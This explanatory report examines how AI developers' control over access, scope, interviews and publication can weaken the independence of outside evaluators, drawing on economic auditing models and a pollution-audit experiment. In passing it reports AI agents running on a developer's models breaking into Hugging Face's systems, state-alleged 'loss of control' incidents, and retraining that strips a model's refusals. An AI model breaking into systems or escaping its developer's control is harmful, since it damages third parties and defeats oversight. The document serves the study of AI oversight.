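# Auditor independence when AI developers control access

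## What independence means and what a company can veto

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. By late 2026, two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, had begun bringing in embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work temporarily inside a developer's offices and systems and then report on its models and safety practices. The companies choose these evaluators, as Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, and set or negotiate the terms of the work. In most places, no law entitles an evaluator to see more than the company agrees to show.

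An audit is an examination of a company's systems or practices for the benefit of people who cannot check for themselves, and a third-party auditor is an outside body that does the examination and reports to those people. In AI, the more common terms are "evaluator" and "assessor", which cover more than auditing. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, lists three jobs for outsiders: confirming the developer's own tests, testing its safety claims by other methods, and supplementing its staff with expertise it lacks. An outsider who only supplements the staff, and reports only to the developer, is closer to a consultant. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, was careful about this difference early on. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described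 its first tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments.

An auditor is independent in fact if nothing influences their judgement, and independent in appearance if nothing about their circumstances would make a reasonable observer doubt that judgement. Outsiders can seldom observe independence in fact, so rules tend to address independence in appearance. The nearest thing AI evaluators have to such a rule is an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its signatories ask that developers neither own nor govern the evaluating organisation, that the two have no other significant business together, that no payment depend on the findings, and that the evaluator keep full editorial control.

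An assessor can be independent in fact without appearing independent. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, is one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal may well be a sign of independence in fact, but a reader of Goodfire's findings could still reasonably wonder whether the firm is independent of a client that recently considered buying it.

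### Eight points of control

Access terms are the conditions that set what an auditor may see, whom it may interview, how long it has access, and what it may publish. An access veto is the company's power to refuse, narrow or end access, or to block publication of findings. In practice, the company exercises this power through ordinary decisions, each of which can change what a report says even if every sentence in it is true.

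The first decision is the choice of auditor. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, test its model Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI in many cases also approves the individual members of its assessors' teams. A developer with doubts about how its AI agents behave unsupervised could hire specialists in biological weapons, who would report accurately on biology while nobody reported on the agents. Auditor shopping, which means choosing or replacing an auditor to get a favourable report, can therefore happen even when every auditor is honest, as long as auditors differ and the company knows how.

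Payment can also affect an evaluator's independence, even when it isn't cash. METR's early partners, for example, gave it computing credits. If much of an evaluator's payroll for next year depends on a client, and it finds a fault that fits either of two severity grades, it can choose the milder one in good faith.

A company can also control the scope of an assessment. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI has published the four areas it wants outside assessors to work on. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it scopes the work and the outside teams apply their own methods. METR's first embedded assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, the company's largest to use reinforcement learning (training by reward). METR sets its own priorities within that run, but its report would not cover a fault that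 arose in a smaller one.

Depth of access to models and records matters just as much. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The field distinguishes three levels:

- With black-box access (AL1) the evaluator types queries and reads the answers.
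- Grey-box access (AL2) adds partial views of the model's internals, fuller documentation and the ability to retrain the model on new data.
- White-box access (AL3) opens everything, including the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model.

An evaluator with black-box access may ask a model for help with a cyberattack a thousand times and report that it refused every time. With grey-box access, the same evaluator might have found that a few hours of retraining removes the refusals.

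Companies also decide which employees an auditor may question. At OpenAI, Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Head Topics' copy of an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale as saying that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the list, but it is hard for them to know whom to ask for. If a list included the designer of a monitoring system but omitted the engineer who remembers that the system was down for a week, the auditor would describe the design correctly but might not learn about the outage.

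The time auditors get also affects how much evidence they see. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated. Reuters reported that the planned two days on site grew to six over three visits, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. If the work had stopped after two days, an equally honest report would have relied on less complete records. Later engagements run longer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.

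A company can have two kinds of control over the publication of an auditor's report. A redaction right lets it remove specified information before the report appears, while publication approval, a much stronger right, lets it decide whether the report appears at all. The companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had a say over which non-public facts were included but no right to approve the report. Redaction alone can still hide how serious a problem is. If an auditor writes that a monitoring system misses some attacks and the company removes the percentage, readers cannot tell whether the system misses 2% of attacks or 40%.

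Buck, who writes on the forum LessWrong and works at Redwood Research, calls it "evidence-laundering" when a report's conclusion depends on facts that the report leaves out. He doesn't mean this as criticism, because the method lets a company share secrets with an auditor and lets the public learn something from them. But readers have to take the auditor's word, so doubts about independence matter most in these reports. The auditor may also not have assessed the company's decision to leave evidence out. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of an Anthropic risk report, METR noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence and that METR had not reviewed whether omitting it was appropriate.

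Finally, the prospect of being invited back affects every other part of an auditor's work. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. Such a call might be as small as writing "we observed gaps in the records" when "the company did not supply the records" would have been equally accurate. How much this risk influences auditors depends on their other options. Buck considers Redwood fairly safe, because it depends little on official relationships with developers and could survive losing them.

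### A biased auditor and an honest one shown too little

Most of these examples involve one of two failures. Either a biased auditor has the necessary evidence but interprets it too favourably, or an honest auditor correctly interprets evidence that is incomplete. We could distinguish them by imagining that a second auditor, with no ties to the company, reviews the same files. If the second auditor reaches a harsher conclusion, the first auditor's judgement was at fault. If both reach the same reassuring but wrong conclusion, the files were inadequate, and replacing the auditor would not have helped.

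Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives an example of how even an honest auditor can miss a problem. External evaluators used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that no such test could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants the embedded role for itself, but the point about timing does not depend on that interest.

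Auditors call it a scope limitation when they cannot obtain evidence they need. Buck describes the dilemma an honest auditor faces in deciding what to conclude from one. If the auditor fills the gap with its best guess, any company doing worse than the guess gains by hiding the facts. If the auditor marks the company down for withholding, the company stops benefiting from secrecy, but the rating no longer measures risk and insiders can dismiss it. AI Lab Watch, a site that rated developers on safety, gave Google a poor mark for security because Google disclosed little, and some staff at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result.

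The two failures also make each other worse. An auditor who fears losing the client may not press for a missing file, or may mention its absence only in a footnote. The published report will look the same whether the company refused to provide the file or the auditor never asked for it.

### The developers' case for control

Developers have serious reasons for keeping a veto, and the most serious is the risk that someone steals the model's weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and nobody can recall the file once it has spread. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to outside researchers it had vetted, but the full model, including the weights, still ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) recount the episode in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*,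 a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

Trade secrets can leak through an evaluator's memory. Someone who has spent months studying a developer's training methods will remember them, and few organisations are competent to do this work, so the same evaluators tend to serve several rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI have worried about this, according to Reuters, and the parties have discussed having company employees watch embedded teams at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both measures would make the auditor less independent, because the first lets the company see what the auditor is looking at and the second makes the auditor depend more heavily on one client.

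A developer cannot freely share some other material. Customers provide their data on the promise that it will stay confidential. Legal privilege, which keeps a company's exchanges with its lawyers out of court, can lapse once the company shows those exchanges to an outsider. This risk is current. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of "loss of control", as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and an auditor of safety practices would want to read the company's internal analysis of those incidents. Anthropic has given METR employee-level access, roughly what its own risk-assessment staff have, but even METR is not allowed to see customer data, privileged material or model architecture, according to Reuters in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

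The Frontier Model Forum argues that external methods vary in quality, experts are scarce, and a detailed description of a safeguard can help someone defeat it. It concludes that developers should select assessors carefully, require proof that they can protect information before sharing any, and then share only the minimum the assessors need. This rule is weak because the developer decides what assessors need when the two disagree. Reuters found that what an evaluator must know to judge a model's risk can overlap with what developers regard as crucial intellectual property.

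### Which access carries which risk

Hurel and colleagues rated how much different kinds of access contribute to each of eight security risks. They consulted 39 experts and held three workshops in late 2025 with evaluators, developers and security specialists. Google supported the project. A high rating means that the access is a primary route to the harm, a medium rating means that it helps appreciably, and a low rating means that it contributes little or indirectly. In the table, "copying the method" means learning enough about training to build a similar model, and "lingering access" means permissions that outlast the job.

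| Kind of access | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Safety bypass | Model theft, weaponisation, stolen credentials, lingering access | Copying the method, accidental exposure |
| Reading model internals | Model theft, accidental exposure | Copying the method, safety bypass, weaponisation, stolen credentials | None |
| Changing model internals | Tampering, safety bypass, weaponisation, lingering access | Model theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials | None |
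| System settings | None | Safety bypass, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, lingering access | Tampering |
| Training data | Copying the method, accidental exposure | Tampering, weaponisation, stolen credentials | Safety bypass |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Copying the method, safety bypass, stolen credentials | Tampering, weaponisation |
| Connected tools and software | Lingering access | Safety bypass | None |
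| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, lingering access | Model theft, tampering, weaponisation, accidental exposure | Copying the method, safety bypass |

The authors rate the power to change a model's internals as the most dangerous access overall, and access to queries and test results as among the safest. These ratings are expert judgements, which the authors call indicative. Many of their real-world examples involve ordinary hackers, criminals or insiders rather than evaluators, but the pattern is still useful.

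Auditors can do much of their work without a copy of the model's weights. According to the Frontier Model Forum, reviewing a developer's methods requires documents on test design and scoring, and reviewing its whole safety argument also requires risk analyses and decision thresholds. Repeating a test requires access to a near-identical model and the original procedures, while adversarial testing requires access to a model with its safeguards in place. The conflict between access and security is sharper for white-box work, which Hurel and colleagues think probably yields the most accurate risk assessments but which exposes the weights to theft.

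The matrix has no separate row for staff interviews, internal messages or incident files. Developers may have good reasons to restrict these, such as legal privilege, but the ratings for model theft don't justify those restrictions. None of the eight risks depends on whether a report's conclusion is favorable to the company. Many of the proposed remedies govern how an auditor handles material, not what it concludes, including secure rooms from which nothing can be exported, session logs, staff screening and accounts that expire.

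There are three competing views on how to keep auditors independent when the company controls access. One is that good contract terms are enough, provided the company gives up any say over conclusions and lets the auditor publish a list of what the company refused to show. Another is that who chooses and pays the auditor matters more than access, because an auditor who depends on the company will interpret even complete files in its favour. The most demanding view is that only a legal right to information is enough, because a company can always refuse or withdraw voluntary access.

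## What economic theory predicts

Economists have studied for decades what happens when a company pays for an outsider's judgement or decides how much the outsider may see. Their models come from financial auditing, corporate disclosure and credit ratings, so they can't establish how AI developers and evaluators will behave. But they show how a veto over access could distort a report without anyone breaking a rule. An auditor might soften a finding to keep a client. A company might hide bad news by refusing access on grounds that look reasonable, or collect several honest opinions and publish only the most favourable.

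### How a client gains leverage over its auditor

In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo explained why an auditor can come to depend on a client even when audit firms compete fiercely. Simunic and Stein (1986) set out her argument in *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing*. The first audit of a company costs more than later ones because the auditor has to learn how the company works. Rival firms know that later audits will cost the winner less, so they bid below the cost of the first audit and expect to recover the loss from later fees.

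Suppose the first audit costs 100 and the next two cost 70 each. Competition would push the fee down to about 80 a year, so the auditor would lose 20 in the first year and earn back 10 in each of the next two. If the client leaves after one year, the auditor never recovers the 20. Economists call the later surplus a quasi-rent, and a client that can take it away has bargaining power over the auditor.

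DeAngelo thought that an auditor's other clients could counteract this. An auditor caught hiding a fault for one client may lose the income from the rest. A large firm has more of that income to lose than a small one, so DeAngelo concluded that larger firms would be more independent.

Access to an AI developer's systems can give the developer the same kind of leverage. The following condition is an illustration based on DeAngelo's argument and does not appear in her paper. An auditor publishes an unfavourable finding if

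q × R ≤ d × L

where q is how much publishing raises the chance of losing access, R is what continued access is worth to the auditor, d is the chance that a suppressed finding comes out anyway, and L is what the auditor loses if it does.

Suppose R is 10 and L is 30, measured in the same unit, and d is 0.1. The expected loss from suppressing the finding is 0.1 × 30, or 3. If q, the amount by which publishing raises the chance of losing access, is 0.5, the expected loss from publishing is 5, and the auditor suppresses the finding. If q is only 0.2, the expected loss from publishing is 2, and the auditor publishes. The company can influence this decision without threatening anyone, because q is the auditor's own estimate, which the auditor may base on how the company treated someone else.

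An access veto can also lower d, because the company that grants access usually holds the records that would expose a softened finding. If d fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the expected cost of suppression would fall to 1.5, and even the auditor with a q of 0.2 would soften its findings. Protecting whistleblowers or giving a second auditor the same files would raise d again.

An evaluator that takes no money from developers still faces this pressure, because R can consist of access itself. A nonprofit that studies frontier models needs access to them. If it loses that access, it may also lose the staff who joined to do the work and the donors who pay for it. Even with admirable motives, an evaluator might tone down a moderate finding this year to keep the access it would need to catch a severe one next year. METR and Redwood acknowledged a similar pressure when they described how they drafted their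 report on the Hugging Face incident.

However, an evaluator with a mission values publication for its own sake, which the condition leaves out. If publishing brings a benefit B, the auditor publishes when q × R ≤ d × L + B. In the example with q at 0.5, a B of 2 is enough for the auditor to publish. Staff who took the job to warn the public may well value publication more than that, though they may also hope to work for a developer one day. Teece and Williamson (1997), in a report for the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, treated independence as a property of auditors' interests, including those of the firm and the individuals in it. An evaluator could have no financial conflict of interest itself while its lead investigator is considering applying for a job with a developer.

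DeAngelo's remedy, a long list of clients, is hard to apply to frontier AI. Suppose an auditor's clients are all worth the same R, and the auditor, if exposed, would lose every client except the one it protected. With n clients, L is (n − 1) × R. R cancels out, so the auditor publishes if n − 1 is at least q ÷ d. When q is 0.5 and d is 0.1, the auditor needs six clients, and there may not be six frontier developers willing to offer deep access. An evaluator that agreed to work for one developer at a time, as the companies and evaluators have discussed, would have no other clients to lose, so L would be zero.

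Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, also regards diversified income as the key private incentive for good auditing. Quasi-rents can corrupt auditors, but in his theory they also help enforce quality, because an auditor with no future business to lose has little financial reason to be honest.

Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall with experience in the way DeAngelo's argument requires, and that she said little about why companies would want a more independent auditor. The first objection does not apply to the access version, because R can be large for reasons unrelated to learning. But the access version treats L as fixed, and L may well grow with the client's size. *Does Size Matter?* (2000), a study of how large clients influence individual audit offices, found that auditors reported more conservatively on their larger clients and attributed this to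 concern for reputation. Similarly, an evaluator would probably lose more by suppressing a fault at a famous AI company than by suppressing the same fault at an obscure one.

In a second 1981 paper, which Simunic and Stein also discussed, DeAngelo defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach and report it. Leverage affects the reporting, and the access terms affect the discovery. If an auditor has a 90% chance of discovering a breach and would report it 80% of the time, the public has a 72% chance of hearing about it. If narrower access cuts the chance of discovery to 40%, the public's chance falls to 32%, or to 40% if the auditor always reports what it finds. Simunic and Stein thought the link between an auditor's deposit and its chance of discovering a breach was very vague.

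### When refusing access is bad news

A company's refusal can also be informative. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why a company might reveal everything even when no law requires it. To apply their reasoning to AI audits, suppose developers score evenly from 0 to 100 on safety practices, each knows its own score, and an auditor with full access reports the score correctly. The public can't see the score of a developer that refuses an audit, so it assumes the score is the average among all developers that refuse.

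If every developer refused an audit, the public would assume that each scored 50, the average. Every developer scoring above 50 would therefore do better by letting the auditor in. The public would then know that those still refusing scored between 0 and 50, and would assume 25. Developers above 25 would then agree to audits, the assumed score would fall to 12.5, and so on, until only the worst developer had nothing to gain from an audit. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, the veto would hardly matter, because the public would infer that a developer refusing an audit had the lowest score.

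Unravelling can't start unless the public notices the refusal. Suppose an auditor asks for 40 files, receives 37, and writes a report that describes only what it read. Readers can't judge the company for withholding three files they don't know about. This is a strong argument for letting auditors publish a list of what they asked for and didn't get, even if the company may redact other details. Readers also have to be suspicious enough to treat silence as bad news, and economists have run experiments to test whether people are.

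Even suspicious readers can't be sure that a refusal hides bad news when some refusals are legitimate. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price if released but wouldn't change the firm's future earnings. In his model, some managers have no information to release, and investors can't tell them apart from managers who are withholding it, so they don't assume the worst about a silent manager.

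The counterpart in AI is a developer that truly can't open up, perhaps because of a promise to customers or because no available auditor can keep the material secure. Suppose half of all developers are in this position, and that they are as good on average as the others. Of 200 developers, 100 can't open and have an average score of 50. The other 100 open only if they score above some cut-off t, so about t of them stay closed, with an average score of t ÷ 2. A developer exactly at the cut-off gains nothing either way, which means that t has to equal the average score of everyone who is closed:

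t = (100 × 50 + t × t ÷ 2) ÷ (100 + t)

The solution is about 41, so roughly 41 developers that could have opened stay closed, along with 100 that couldn't open. The public assumes they all score 41. A developer that scores 5 gains 36 points by refusing to open, while one that scores 90 but can't open loses 49.

The problem persists when good excuses are rare, as the same calculation shows for other shares of developers that can't open.

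| Developers truly unable to open | Others stay closed if they score below | All developers that stay closed | Closed developers that could have opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 24 | 32% | 68% |
| 50% | 41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 49 | 95% | 5% |

If one developer in ten has a good reason to refuse access, almost a third refuse, and about two-thirds of those could have granted it. Checking the reasons would change this. If an independent lawyer confirmed that a file was privileged, or a security specialist confirmed that sharing it was unsafe, readers could excuse that refusal. Unverified refusals would then look as bad as they do in Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning.

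Readers can infer less from a developer's refusal to hand over a model's weights than from its refusal to let an auditor interview engineers, because every developer has good reason to guard its weights.

Other developers could open up but would lose money by doing so. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, which sets out a theory of why managers disclose selectively, defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows. Trade secrets about training fit that definition. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model of costly disclosure can be applied here. Suppose every developer can open, but doing so costs each the equivalent of 10 points. At the cut-off, a developer's score minus 10 equals the average score of the closed developers, which is half its own score. The cut-off is therefore 20, and developers below it stay closed. At a cost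 of 50 points nobody opens, and at a cost of 5 points only those below 10 stay closed. Besides protecting secrets, secure rooms and similar precautions could therefore lead more developers to open by lowering the cost.

Access is rarely all or nothing, and a rule that made it so might backfire. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a model that Beyer and Dye used to study whether banning half-truths leads managers to disclose more. In the model, a manager has two pieces of information that matter to investors and wants to make the firm look as valuable as possible. A ban stops the manager from disclosing only the flattering piece, but the manager may respond by disclosing neither.

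A developer with good security and an embarrassing record of incidents might similarly refuse an audit that covers both and accept one that covers only security. The public would learn something from the narrower audit, provided the report made clear that the auditor had not seen the incident records. Otherwise, readers might assume that the good findings on security applied to the company as a whole.

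### When companies can shop for an auditor

A company that can choose its auditor can obtain a misleading report without hiding files or pressuring anyone. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, modelled sellers of financial assets who see several credit ratings and disclose only the most favourable. Sellers gain little from shopping for ratings when an asset is simple, because agencies rate it similarly, but shopping becomes worthwhile once assets are complex enough for the ratings to differ.

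Suppose a developer's true score is 50, and each auditor's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within 10 points of it. A single estimate is right on average, but the highest of three estimates would average 55. If the methods are cruder and the estimates fall anywhere within 30 points, the highest of three would be 65 on average. AI evaluation may well be closer to the cruder case. The Frontier Model Forum argues for selecting assessors carefully because external methods vary in quality. That variation is also a reason to expect that selection could make the developer look better than it is.

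*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models agencies that inflate their ratings as well as companies that shop around for good ones. In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and a rating agency receives a private signal about it that is right more often than not. The agency posts a fee and proposes a rating, and the issuer (the company selling the investment) decides whether to pay for the rating and publish it. Issuers don't pay for bad ratings. Some investors understand these incentives, while others take a published rating at face value.

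A rating agency with no competitors inflates its rating when the fee exceeds the value of the reputation it expects to lose. This is similar to the leverage condition with q set to 1, because the agency is certain to lose its fee if it honestly gives a bad rating. The counterpart of d is the chance that an investment with a bad signal is bad and then fails, which is 0.4 if the signal is right 80% of the time and bad investments fail half the time. An AI auditor may be in a similar position if its client must approve publication and its next engagement depends on producing reports the client is willing to publish.

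Bolton and colleagues also found that competition can make matters worse. When agencies are honest, investors and issuers together do better with one agency than with two, because a second agency gives the issuer another chance of a good rating. Suppose again that each signal is right 80% of the time. One honest agency mistakenly approves a bad investment 20% of the time. If there are two and their errors are independent, at least one approves it 36% of the time. When the other disagrees, the issuer can publish only the good rating, and investors who take ratings at face value don't learn of the disagreement.

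A single auditor is still not always the safest choice. In the same model, two honest agencies do better than one that inflates, and agencies that always inflate leave the market worse off than having no ratings. Ho (2019), a doctoral dissertation on accounting services, found that audit quality is highest at an intermediate level of competition. Auditors with a monopoly have little incentive to put in effort, and very intense competition pushes auditors towards other sources of revenue.

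In the model, an agency is also more likely to inflate ratings when the issuer brings repeat business or larger deals, and when reputation matters less. Bolton and colleagues also describe a related model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, in which an agency builds its reputation with accurate ratings and later exploits it by selling inflated ones. If evaluators behaved this way, candid early reports would be weak evidence of what they would do once their approval became valuable.

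In Bolton and colleagues' model, if the issuer has to pay before it learns the rating, the agency no longer gains from inflating it, but the issuer can still shop for a better rating. If the agency must also publish every rating that an issuer has paid for, shopping stops, and the two rules together give the best outcome possible in the model. But an agency paid in advance might skimp on the work, so Bolton and colleagues also want someone to oversee its methods.

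For AI audits, the closest equivalent of an upfront fee is access that the developer can't cut short after seeing the draft findings. The equivalent of compulsory publication would be a public register of every audit a developer starts, including any it abandons. Without a register, a developer could try the strictest evaluator first and then switch to a more lenient one without the public knowing. Even with a register, it could informally ask evaluators how they tend to judge a certain kind of fault before hiring one. Bolton and colleagues expected similar informal discussions to make it hard to eliminate shopping for credit ratings.

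### Predictions and weak assumptions

If these models apply to AI audits, we should be able to observe several patterns:

- Auditors describe faults more mildly when one developer accounts for more of their work or access, especially if nobody else is likely to find the fault.
- Developers grant more access once refusals become public, and those that open up first have better practices than those that hold out.
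- Refusals cluster around the excuses that outsiders find hardest to check, such as security and legal privilege.
- Developers that can quietly drop an auditor publish more flattering reports, and the effect is largest for questions on which competent auditors disagree.
- Guaranteeing an auditor's pay and access in advance makes findings harsher, but doesn't stop a company from choosing which reports to publish.

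Some of the assumptions behind these predictions are safer than others. The leverage condition assumes that an auditor has found a fault and is deciding what to do about it. A real auditor may never reach that point, because the hope of being invited back can influence which faults seem worth pursuing. A contract that forbids retaliation would lower q, but it might do little for an auditor who doesn't notice this influence.

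Reputation can discipline auditors only if somebody finds out what they did. Bolton and colleagues assume that when an investment fails, investors can tell perfectly whether the rating agency lied, and they call this assumption somewhat extreme. It is harder to accept for AI, because a dangerous fault might cause no visible harm for years, and the developer could still own the records needed to judge the auditor when the harm appeared.

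The disclosure models assume that a company knows what it is hiding. A developer may be unsure how dangerous its own model is, and may refuse an audit partly because it would rather not find out. The example with legitimate refusals also assumes that developers with good reasons to refuse are as safe as the rest. Developers with the most capable models have the strongest reasons to guard them and may also pose the greatest risks, so even a justified refusal could be a sign of higher risk.

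Shopping for an auditor helps a developer only if auditors make different mistakes. If a developer gives three evaluators the same narrow access, they will probably miss the same faults, so the developer gains little by choosing among them.

The assumption with the largest consequences is that the audience treats a refusal to disclose as a bad sign. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, trusting investors who see no rating keep their original opinion. If most readers of AI audits do the same, unravelling stops at its first step. The public in the earlier example would still assume a score of 50 for any developer that refused an audit, so every developer below 50 could refuse without harming its reputation.

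## What controlled experiments found

Experimenters can test some of these predictions by changing who hires an auditor, how the auditor earns money or what the audience learns, and comparing the results with a control group. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the fullest test so far of changing who hires and pays auditors, which ran for two years at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, in collaboration with the state's pollution regulator.

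### Pollution audits in Gujarat

From 1996, Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose an audit firm and paid it directly. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent their report to both the plant and the regulator.

Plants, auditors and regulators all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the system had strict formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, and those that stayed in the ordinary system during the experiment paid about $480 on average. A proper audit cost roughly $800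 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had never taken.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in a reformed system, which differed from the ordinary one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
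- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these repeat visits back-checks.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

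Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the ordinary system, where auditors had no reason to expect it. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups. In the table below, "just under the limit" means 75% to 100% of the legal maximum, and particulates are fine airborne particles that damage health.

| Out of every 100 readings | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
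|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: within the limit, according to back-checks | 56 | 62 |
| All pollutants: within the limit, according to auditors | 85 | 67 |
| Particulates: just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19 | 14 |
| Particulates: just under the limit, according to auditors | 73 | 39 |

In the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported about 29 readings in every 100 as within the limit. The reform cut this to roughly five, a drop of about 80%. Auditors in the ordinary system also tended to report figures just under the limit, which presumably attracted less attention than very low ones. The reform made this much less common but didn't end it.

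By the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms were working in both the reformed system and the ordinary one. The researchers found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a reformed plant than at an ordinary one. Better auditors joining the reformed system therefore can't explain the improvement.

The reformed plants also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, although the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

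The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit were therefore unlikely to be punished even if the audit was accurate. An accurate audit of an AI developer might similarly change little unless someone with power over the developer acts on it.

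The reform changed several parts of the leverage condition at once. A plant could no longer replace its auditor, so an auditor who honestly reported a bad reading had little risk of losing the work (a low q). Back-checks made false readings more likely to be caught (a higher d), and the bonus in the second year directly rewarded auditors for accuracy.

Duflo and colleagues tested these changes as a package and had too few plants to test them separately, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They doubt that some would have worked alone. A plant could have paid its assigned auditor on the side if there had been no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still have brought an auditor work without random assignment.

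There is weaker evidence on two parts of the reform, the bonus and the back-checks. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Auditors who had recently had a back-check became more accurate at plants in the ordinary system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check their work there too. If so, the fear of discovery improved reports even where the plant still chose and paid the auditor.

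The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and back-checkers might have started colluding if it had gone on longer. The central pool held money raised for the study, whereas proposals to fund AI auditors from a shared pool would usually need developers or governments to pay into it. The experiment didn't test whether the plants would have accepted a charge to fund the pool.

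### What the reform left unchanged

Auditors could enter the plants under both systems, so the experiment tested how auditors were selected, paid and checked, but not the effect of access. Auditors in both groups also arranged their visits in advance. A plant could switch on its filters or run its boiler at a lower load that day, and an honest auditor would accurately record an unusually clean plant. Advance notice can't explain the large difference between the groups, because both had it, but it might explain some of the false readings that remained after the reform.

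In each year, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group filed no audit report, even though the penalty could be closure and the loss of water and electricity. Some had a valid reason, such as an earlier ruling that they were exempt, while others disputed the requirement or risked the penalty. The reform did not significantly change how many plants filed.

The reform's effect on emissions was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, among the plants that filed audits. Duflo and colleagues took this as support for the idea that especially dirty plants in the ordinary system didn't file. This is close to the prediction of Dye's model, in which some companies stay silent for good reasons and others hide among them. Changing who chose and paid the auditor did little about either group.

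Even the back-checks depended on access, because a second team had to enter the plant without notice and take samples from the same place with the same methods. A second evaluator repeating part of an AI audit might need the same version of the model, the same internal records and interviews with the same staff. A developer that could refuse this access could prevent the check.

None of the experiments described here, in Gujarat or in the laboratory, varied how much an auditor could see. To test the effect of access directly, researchers could plant known faults in a model and its records, then give randomly chosen evaluators different levels of access. They could count how many faults each group found and how many it reported, to distinguish missed faults from faults that evaluators found but did not report.

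### When investors hire the auditor

Laboratory experiments are less realistic than the Gujarat study, but they can isolate the effect of a single rule. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) created experimental markets, varied who could hire and fire the auditor, and measured breaches of independence directly. Moving that power from managers to investors significantly reduced the proportion of breaches. Further analysis suggested that fewer breaches also raised the total economic gains in the market.

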